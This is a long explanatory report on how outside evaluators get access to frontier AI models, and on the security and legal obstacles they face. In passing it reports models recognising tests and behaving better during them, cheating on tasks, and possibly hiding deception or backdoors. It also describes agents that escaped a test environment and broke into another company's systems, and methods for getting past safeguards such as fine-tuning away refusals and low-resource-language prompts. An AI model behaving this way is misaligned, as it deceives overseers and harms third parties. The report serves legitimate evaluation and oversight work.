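# Outside researchers and AI developers: access to models, computing power and data, and the conflicts of interest

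## What outside researchers need from AI developers

Outside researchers study AI systems but do not work for the companies that build them. They include university scientists, nonprofit testing groups, consultancies and government institutes. Much of their research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

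Governments have an interest in this work because they have little direct information. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe regulators as relying on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and press coverage, with no direct view of what a developer's systems can do. Researchers who hope to give regulators better information usually need something from the developer first, even if it is only a working user account.

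### Models and the ways to reach them

Most frontier models are large language models. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* explained in March 2024 that developers train these models to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, and that the trained models can then answer questions and carry out basic reasoning and planning. Current models also work as agents, using software tools over many steps to finish a task.

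Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, modify it and examine its internal computations. Some developers publish their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their strongest models secret because a copy of the weights is in effect a copy of the product. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so a test result for one may not hold for the one that reaches the public. Updates after release raise the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on third-party assessment, reports that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment.

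Outside researchers mostly use a model through an application programming interface, or API. The researcher's program sends text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receives the answer. The weights never leave the developer's machines. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluations so far have tested checkpoints through an API. Researchers can learn a good deal this way, but they can learn some things only with other levels of access.

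Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It can contain evidence that the final answer lacks, such as a remark that the task looks like a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators worry that models increasingly recognize tests and behave better during them. Developers often show outside users only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it.

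Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse. The developer may train the model to decline certain requests, filter them out before they reach it, or watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Researchers test models and safeguards mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions, and red teaming, which is a hands-on attempt to make the system do something dangerous or forbidden. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes red teaming as slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but still able to detect improvement after models reach the top benchmark scores. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. NPR notes that the details of how testers reached the results can be scant.

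### What a study needs

An outside researcher dealing with an AI developer mainly needs a model to test, information about it, compute (the processing power for the tests), permission, and freedom to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources an evaluation depends on: compute, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names both access and the developer's permission. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds information about the system.

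Suppose a developer claims in its system card that its chatbot refuses almost all requests for help with dangerous biology. A university group suspects that the chatbot refuses such requests less often in Swahili than in English, and sets out to check.

The group cannot study a model it cannot access, and developers use some models inside the company before any outsider can open an account. If the group has access to the model but no information about it, it can count refusals but not explain them. A refusal might come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and the developer might have changed the checkpoint halfway through the test. The group also needs the original prompts and scoring rules to compare its figure with the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, concedes in its report on third-party assessments that a proper replication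 may require a near-identical model version and full documentation, and that both are often hard to get.

Too little compute makes the study unreliable in a way that is harder to notice. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a test of 200 prompts will find no failures about 82 percent of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times). With 5,000 prompts, that chance falls below 1 percent. A group with only enough compute for the smaller test may therefore, in good faith, publish a reassuring result about an unsafe system.

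Permission matters because the group's prompts look just like those of a would-be poisoner, so the developer's monitoring may suspend the account. Terms of service can also deter researchers before they begin. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* points to clauses against "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which on a broad reading cover ordinary research methods. If the group completes the study under an agreement that lets the developer block publication, the developer may well fix the fault, but a government official who reads the system card will still see only the old claim.

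Outside researchers also need enough time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio made the disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

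### Who does the testing

The specialist evaluators are small, and most are nonprofits. NPR quotes an estimate that there are a few dozen worldwide. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop such tests, according to TIME. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems and how to evaluate them. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

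The two government bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute tests frontier models for the British government and builds evaluation tools. It also belongs to an international network of institutes that has completed its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators (UK AISI, 2026). CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that allowed it to test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

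University groups make up much of the rest. For instance, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produced HELM, a widely used framework for comparing language models.

Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by the evaluator's tie to the developer. The developer's own staff do first-party evaluations, contractors do second-party evaluations, and people with no contract with the developer do third-party evaluations. The California report lists three advantages of third-party evaluation: thousands of people are willing to do it, they are more varied than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the company.

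Others use "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to assessors whom developers themselves engage. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which might include a colleague from another department. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of third-party testing unless they know the terms of the engagement. Some cases are also hard to classify. METR tests unreleased models by arrangement with developers but takes no fee, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. "Invited evaluator" is a safer term for an organization that works under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid.

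The relationship takes several forms. In the loosest, a researcher buys access to a public API, and the developer may never learn of the study. Developers also give researchers free or discounted use of their models through API credits; Adan and colleagues cite an Anthropic program for safety research. The two sides work more closely on joint papers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reporting flaws in AI products. Its authors were mostly academics but included a Google employee, and the experts they consulted included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

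Developers also commission tests. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts a 2024 workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described a network of external red teamers, assessments by specialists such as the government institutes, and research collaborations, including one with Stanford on HELM.

The newest form is the embedded team, whose members work inside the developer with some of the access that employees have. Charnock and colleagues date the first case to March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. (NPR calls Anthropic's September deal with the consulting firm Accenture the first embedded partnership, but that larger commercial arrangement came six months after METR's work.) The heads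 of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

### Control over the means of study

In all of these arrangements, the developer being studied controls what researchers need to study it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluations require. Developers therefore largely determine what is assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

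This control can limit even a serious investigation. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most companies would not have let investigators in after such an event. But the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report.

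Individual staff may also stop sharing information with outside researchers. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on candid conversations with staff have reason to worry that staff may become less candid.

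Developers have legitimate reasons for control. They cannot recall stolen model weights, and the details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that exact replication may expose company secrets or depend on infrastructure that a developer cannot securely share. These reasons justify limits on who sees what, but they do not explain why the developer should also choose the research questions or approve the conclusions. The word "independent" causes confusion here because people use it to refer to who pays for the work, who chooses the questions, or who decides what gets published.

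METR has stricter rules on payment than most outside researchers. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it still depends on AI companies for large amounts of free model access, and NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this access and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

The questions outside researchers examine depend on the type of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness assessments, in which they apply their own methods. Even a careful confirmatory assessment can miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

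Researchers who help design an evaluation may still be unable to run it themselves. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also examined, researchers who controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partly independent. This is partly because Adan and colleagues define independence to include being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. The definition still seems sensible, because researchers who lose access to a provider's models cannot check whether later versions are safer.

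Researchers with more access to a developer's systems can have less freedom to publish. A researcher with an ordinary paid account sees little beyond the model's answers, but has no evaluation contract that lets the developer veto the paper. An embedded evaluator may see internal logs and monitoring systems, but will usually have agreed beforehand on what they can disclose outside the company.

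## Levels of access to a model and what each can show

Researchers usually describe their access by how much of a model's inner workings they can see. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights and all the internal computations. Black-box access is often enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden goal is much harder, and the need to test such claims is the main argument for deeper access.

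Papers draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat the model's raw scores for each possible next word, called logits, as gray-box information. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists logits alongside black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions, without access to the model's internals. An evaluator that reports "gray-box access" should therefore list what it received.

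### Black-box access

A black-box test can establish that a capability exists. If a model writes a working cyberattack even once, researchers don't need to see its weights to know it can write one. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticize governments for relying on behavioral tests, but they accept that such tests are enough to show that a capability is present and to measure bias or robustness. They consider the tests insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

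*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. With this access, an auditor can examine the system itself, invent new tests, and apply the same methods to models built in different ways. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That claim is harder to believe now, because evaluators worry more than they did in 2024 that models may recognize tests and behave differently during them.

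*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With only that access, evaluators can try just a small share of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the result. They may also misidentify why the model answered as it did, because they know too little about its design.

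One example of the problem with inputs is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a string of ten lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion candidates, and a tester who tries a million of them has almost no chance of finding it. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting both backdoors and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

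Black-box access to the public product is weaker still. Safeguards hide some of what the model can do, rate limits restrict the number of trials, and anything dangerous the researcher finds is already in public use.

### Versions without safeguards, raw reasoning and checkpoints

A developer can make black-box tests much more informative without revealing the model's internals. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters around the model. OpenAI had disabled the biological content filter when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's fixed-question tests, and its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive.

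Tests of the safeguards measure how often the protected model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best performers refuse more than 90 percent. A government needs these results as well as tests of the unprotected model. Refusal rates alone don't show how much harm would follow once someone defeats the safeguards, while seeing only what the unprotected model can do may lead a government to overestimate the danger of the product people actually use.

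Raw chains of thought help evaluators tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability, refused, or failed on purpose. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped the evaluators conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and it exposed many cases of cheating on tasks. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for some of its confidence that the results were not misleading.

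By 2026 this kind of access had broadened, at least for METR. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API.

SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". A researcher with checkpoints from different stages of training can look for when a behavior appeared or disappeared. For example, if a model stops giving dangerous answers immediately after safety training, it may have learned to withhold the knowledge but still have it. *AI Integrity* (2026), on defending models against backdoors, recommends that developers run black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint.

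### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The evaluator can therefore give 1 percent as the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials, here 3/300.

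A failure rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

Even the 1 percent bound depends on the trials resembling real use. Ten requests, each reworded 30 times, are not 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next. Attackers also look for the inputs most likely to work, and try repeatedly. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

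Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, weakens the evidence more. If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 270 of the 300 trials, only the other 30 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises to about 10 percent. If it recognizes all 300, the evaluator has no bound. More trials of the same kind do not help because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised evaluation awareness as a concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

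The developer can also change the conditions after the test without changing the weights, by adding a tool, loosening a filter, rewriting the system prompt or sending some requests to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "configuration drift." If a chatbot passes 300 trials without internet access and the developer gives it a browser the following week, the 1 percent figure no longer describes the product.

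### Gray-box access

Gray-box access reduces the number of trials a researcher needs. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" would be dangerous, a black-box tester needs thousands of samples to measure that chance with any precision. A researcher who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer can get the figure from a single run. This works best for short answers, since a model can word long instructions in countless ways.

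Researchers with gray-box access may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do. This is especially relevant when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. Researchers have to make sure that their training examples did not teach the model the ability they are testing. If fine-tuning fails to bring out a dangerous ability, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than refusals are, but a more skilled team might still succeed.

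Developers can also share the scores from their safety filters. An outside tester normally learns only whether a filter blocked a prompt. With the scores, the tester can see how close each attempt came to getting through and adjust the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes this kind of information, along with several versions of the safeguards and details of known weaknesses.

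OpenAI has at various times offered outsiders two forms of gray-box access, fine-tuning and next-word probabilities. But outsiders may get one without the other, and the two give researchers very different tools.

### White-box access and training data

With white-box access, researchers can see a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. Gradients can help researchers find prompts that might break a safeguard, which a black-box tester has to guess. Researchers can also change the activations and see whether a suppressed behavior appears.

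Researchers can use activations to look for deception. They collect honest and deceptive answers, record the activations behind each, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu present this as a reason to give evaluators more access than they already have. But a probe needs labeled examples of deception to learn from, and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception in a new model may have none.

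Training data can show whether the model saw the test questions, in which case a high score could reflect memory, or whether it was trained on poisoned examples that created a backdoor. The data can also suggest which dangerous subjects the model had a chance to learn. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from a list of excluded topics, through the share of material with both peaceful and harmful uses, to controlled searches of the dataset. As of January 2026, they had found no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than the basic kind of disclosure.

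They also reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its value comes mainly from models with published weights and from staged exercises. In one exercise, a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that access can affect whether a team finds a hidden objective, but it does not show how much the weights helped and how much the data did.

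Even full access would not let an auditor certify that a model has no hidden goals, because the auditor could see every number in the model without knowing what most of them represent. *AI Integrity* says white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but warns that a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a lot of computing power. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations mean, is not mature enough to verify such claims on its own.

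### Can other resources replace deeper access?

Developers that refuse to give deeper access to a model might offer something else, such as more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether such trades work. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks, varying how much of the target model the probe could see, the number of queries it could use, and the size of the probe. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good audits.

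In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes improved the estimate more than deeper access did. Access was decisive in the second task, where the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with published weights. Opening one hidden layer to the auditor brought most of the benefit of access, and more queries and larger probes helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help when the models told kinds of lies that the probe had not seen in training.

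Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. The experiments suggest that this claim is too strong for a fairness audit but about right for an audit in which the developer may be cheating. They do not settle the question for frontier models, because the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the researchers knew the right answers throughout. Goyal and colleagues also note that better-designed probes might achieve more with the same resources.

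An outside evaluator should decide which claim to test before deciding what access to request. For example, a regulator checking whether a chatbot treats two groups differently should probably ask to run more queries, while one checking whether a model is lying has a stronger reason to ask for its activations.

### Information, time and the AL1–AL3 scale

Charnock and colleagues describe three dimensions of access: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine these into three access levels.

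AL1 is black-box access with "minimal" information. The evaluator can use checkpoints, helpful-only versions and raw chains of thought, and can turn the filters on and off. The information is still fairly detailed. It includes the system prompt, a list of topics excluded from the training data, a summary of the developer's own results, and how the filters work and how well they perform. At AL2, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model and see next-word probabilities and filter scores, and it receives a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts.

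The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. It matches the levels to three interpretations of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and considers AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

The scale is useful for negotiation, but it hasn't ended the confusion over terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but places the raw chain of thought at AL2, so a developer that shares it could claim a higher level under one paper than under the other.

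Access in practice falls furthest short in how long it lasts. Charnock and colleagues require at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025, and its evaluation took three weeks. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, eight calendar days including a weekend. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on April 23, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

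Other evaluators have had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the testing durations that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. According to the system cards quoted in the post, the UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Many system cards give no duration, so these cases may not be typical.

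With a week or two, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. They usually don't have time to build a new test for an unexpected behavior, fix the test when it breaks and run it again. Deeper access saves some time, because next-word probabilities reduce the number of samples needed, but evaluators also need time to use it. Thousands of pages of internal records are of little use in a one-week evaluation. Longer testing causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that after 20 business days the version the evaluator tested differs from the one about to be released.

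### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to describe how much confidence an audit of the company can justify and what could still be wrong after it. AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
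| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; internal records; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

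The main division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. The higher levels are meant to catch deception too. AAL-4 is supposed to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The scale also covers parts of a company that evaluators cannot assess by testing a single model. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal model with permission to change the company's code. An evaluator could test the chatbot thoroughly and draw a correct conclusion about it, but readers might wrongly apply that conclusion to the whole company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

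In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. It recommended that level for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible. These sums are small for a leading developer, so secrecy and staff time are probably bigger obstacles than price.

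### The security case against deep access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, evaluators and governments. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against different harms, including model theft, tampering, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access.

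Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access in the matrix. It rates high for tampering and jailbreaks, because someone who can alter the weights can remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Permission to read the internals rates high for theft. Ordinary querying is among the least risky kinds overall, but it rates medium for theft because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers. Access to next-word probabilities makes some secrets easier to extract, and researchers have used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and design.

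The ratings are informed judgments, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily involve outside evaluators. The example that comes closest is Meta's LLaMA model. In 2023, Meta gave it to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting researchers study weights that stay on the developer's servers.

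Most replies to the security case rely on this difference. Researchers can request activations or gradients through a restricted API while the weights stay with the developer. For documents, *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a small team examines confidential records without passing them to colleagues who could exploit them. Auditors can also work at the developer's offices on monitored computers. Time limits reduce a more ordinary risk, that an account stays active after the evaluation ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and access limited to what the evaluation requires.

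These measures make a blanket refusal hard to justify, but some create problems for evaluators. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns of queries for signs of theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments that the developer cannot monitor, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass the test. Both concerns are reasonable, but an ordinary API cannot fully address both.

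A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer chip, might allow a test to run while hiding the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

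## Testing without the developer's invitation

Secure enclaves and expiring credentials help only researchers a developer has agreed to admit. Everyone else has to use an ordinary account or a model with published weights. An ordinary account is enough for many black-box tests, but safety research often breaks the terms of use.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective November 20, 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears among the rules on training other models and probably does not override the ban on safety testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from bypassing the guardrails without its prior authorization, for instance by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs.

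The university group that wants to compare a chatbot's refusals in English and Swahili would have trouble with both policies, because OpenAI did not ask for the test and Anthropic would have to approve the dangerous requests. But the group has good reason for its suspicion. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders discovered in released models, including one found in 2023 that could let requests in less common languages get past GPT-4's safeguards.

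If the developer's monitoring flags the group, it may lose its account. Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, slower access, a suspension or a ban, and a banned user is not allowed to return through another account. The group's members probably use the same account for unrelated research, so they would lose access for that work as well as for the Swahili study.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether Midjourney plagiarizes images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

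This evidence comes from the authors' experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They concede that it leaves out people who never started such research, so deterrence may be more common than their account suggests. Some who did start waited to see what happened to others, chose milder attacks than they wanted to, or shared their results only with close contacts.

Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing a safety researcher, so researchers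 are more likely to lose their accounts than to be sued. But it is unclear how far the 1986 law applies to prompts, and few graduate students can afford to fight a case in court.

In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss tried to reduce the legal risk by petitioning the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. Security researchers already had a similar exemption, according to a summary written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Librarian of Congress rejected Weiss's petition in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that bias researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

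### The safe harbor proposal

The proposal by Longpre and colleagues covers researchers' accounts as well as lawsuits. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It treats such research as authorized under the anti-hacking law, gives up any claim under Section 1201, and waives the terms of use that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that the research was in good faith. The developer cannot be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

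A company can waive its own legal claims, but it cannot exempt researchers from criminal law, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Governments would have to protect researchers from prosecution in those places. The US Department of Justice took a step like this in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research. CyberScoop describes a newer industry effort to offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI systems.

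In the technical part, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even when the research is against its interests. It also sets up an appeals process and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. This part matters more to most researchers, because a promise not to sue doesn't help them much if their accounts are suspended.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the developer has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

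Someone still has to decide who counts as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues would prefer that universities, nonprofits or a government program do this. Approved researchers would use the approving institution's access keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to that institution. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

If developers refuse to share this power, researchers could register their names, goals and timetable in advance. If a developer's monitoring flagged an account, the developer would check the registration before suspending the account. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision in about 30 days. In this version, the developer would also check whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, which might have excluded Southen. The authors warn that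 developers might accept only a few partners or leave out critical ones.

### What developers have adopted

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the paper. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

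More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, even though many prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

OpenAI has since kept part of the legal protection. As of November 2025, the rules of its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, also included a promise of safe harbor for research on "model issues". The rules override any conflicting agreement, which should include the ban on unsolicited safety testing. A cautious researcher might still hesitate, because the usage policies forbid what the bounty rules appear to permit. OpenAI also hears appeals against suspensions, but it reviews them itself,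 whereas the proposal called for independent review.

Anthropic has not gone as far. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities in its websites and apps and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The company welcomes emails about jailbreaks, but the policy's safe harbor does not cover the testing that produces them. Under its May 2026 bug bounty rules, Anthropic still decides in its "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith.

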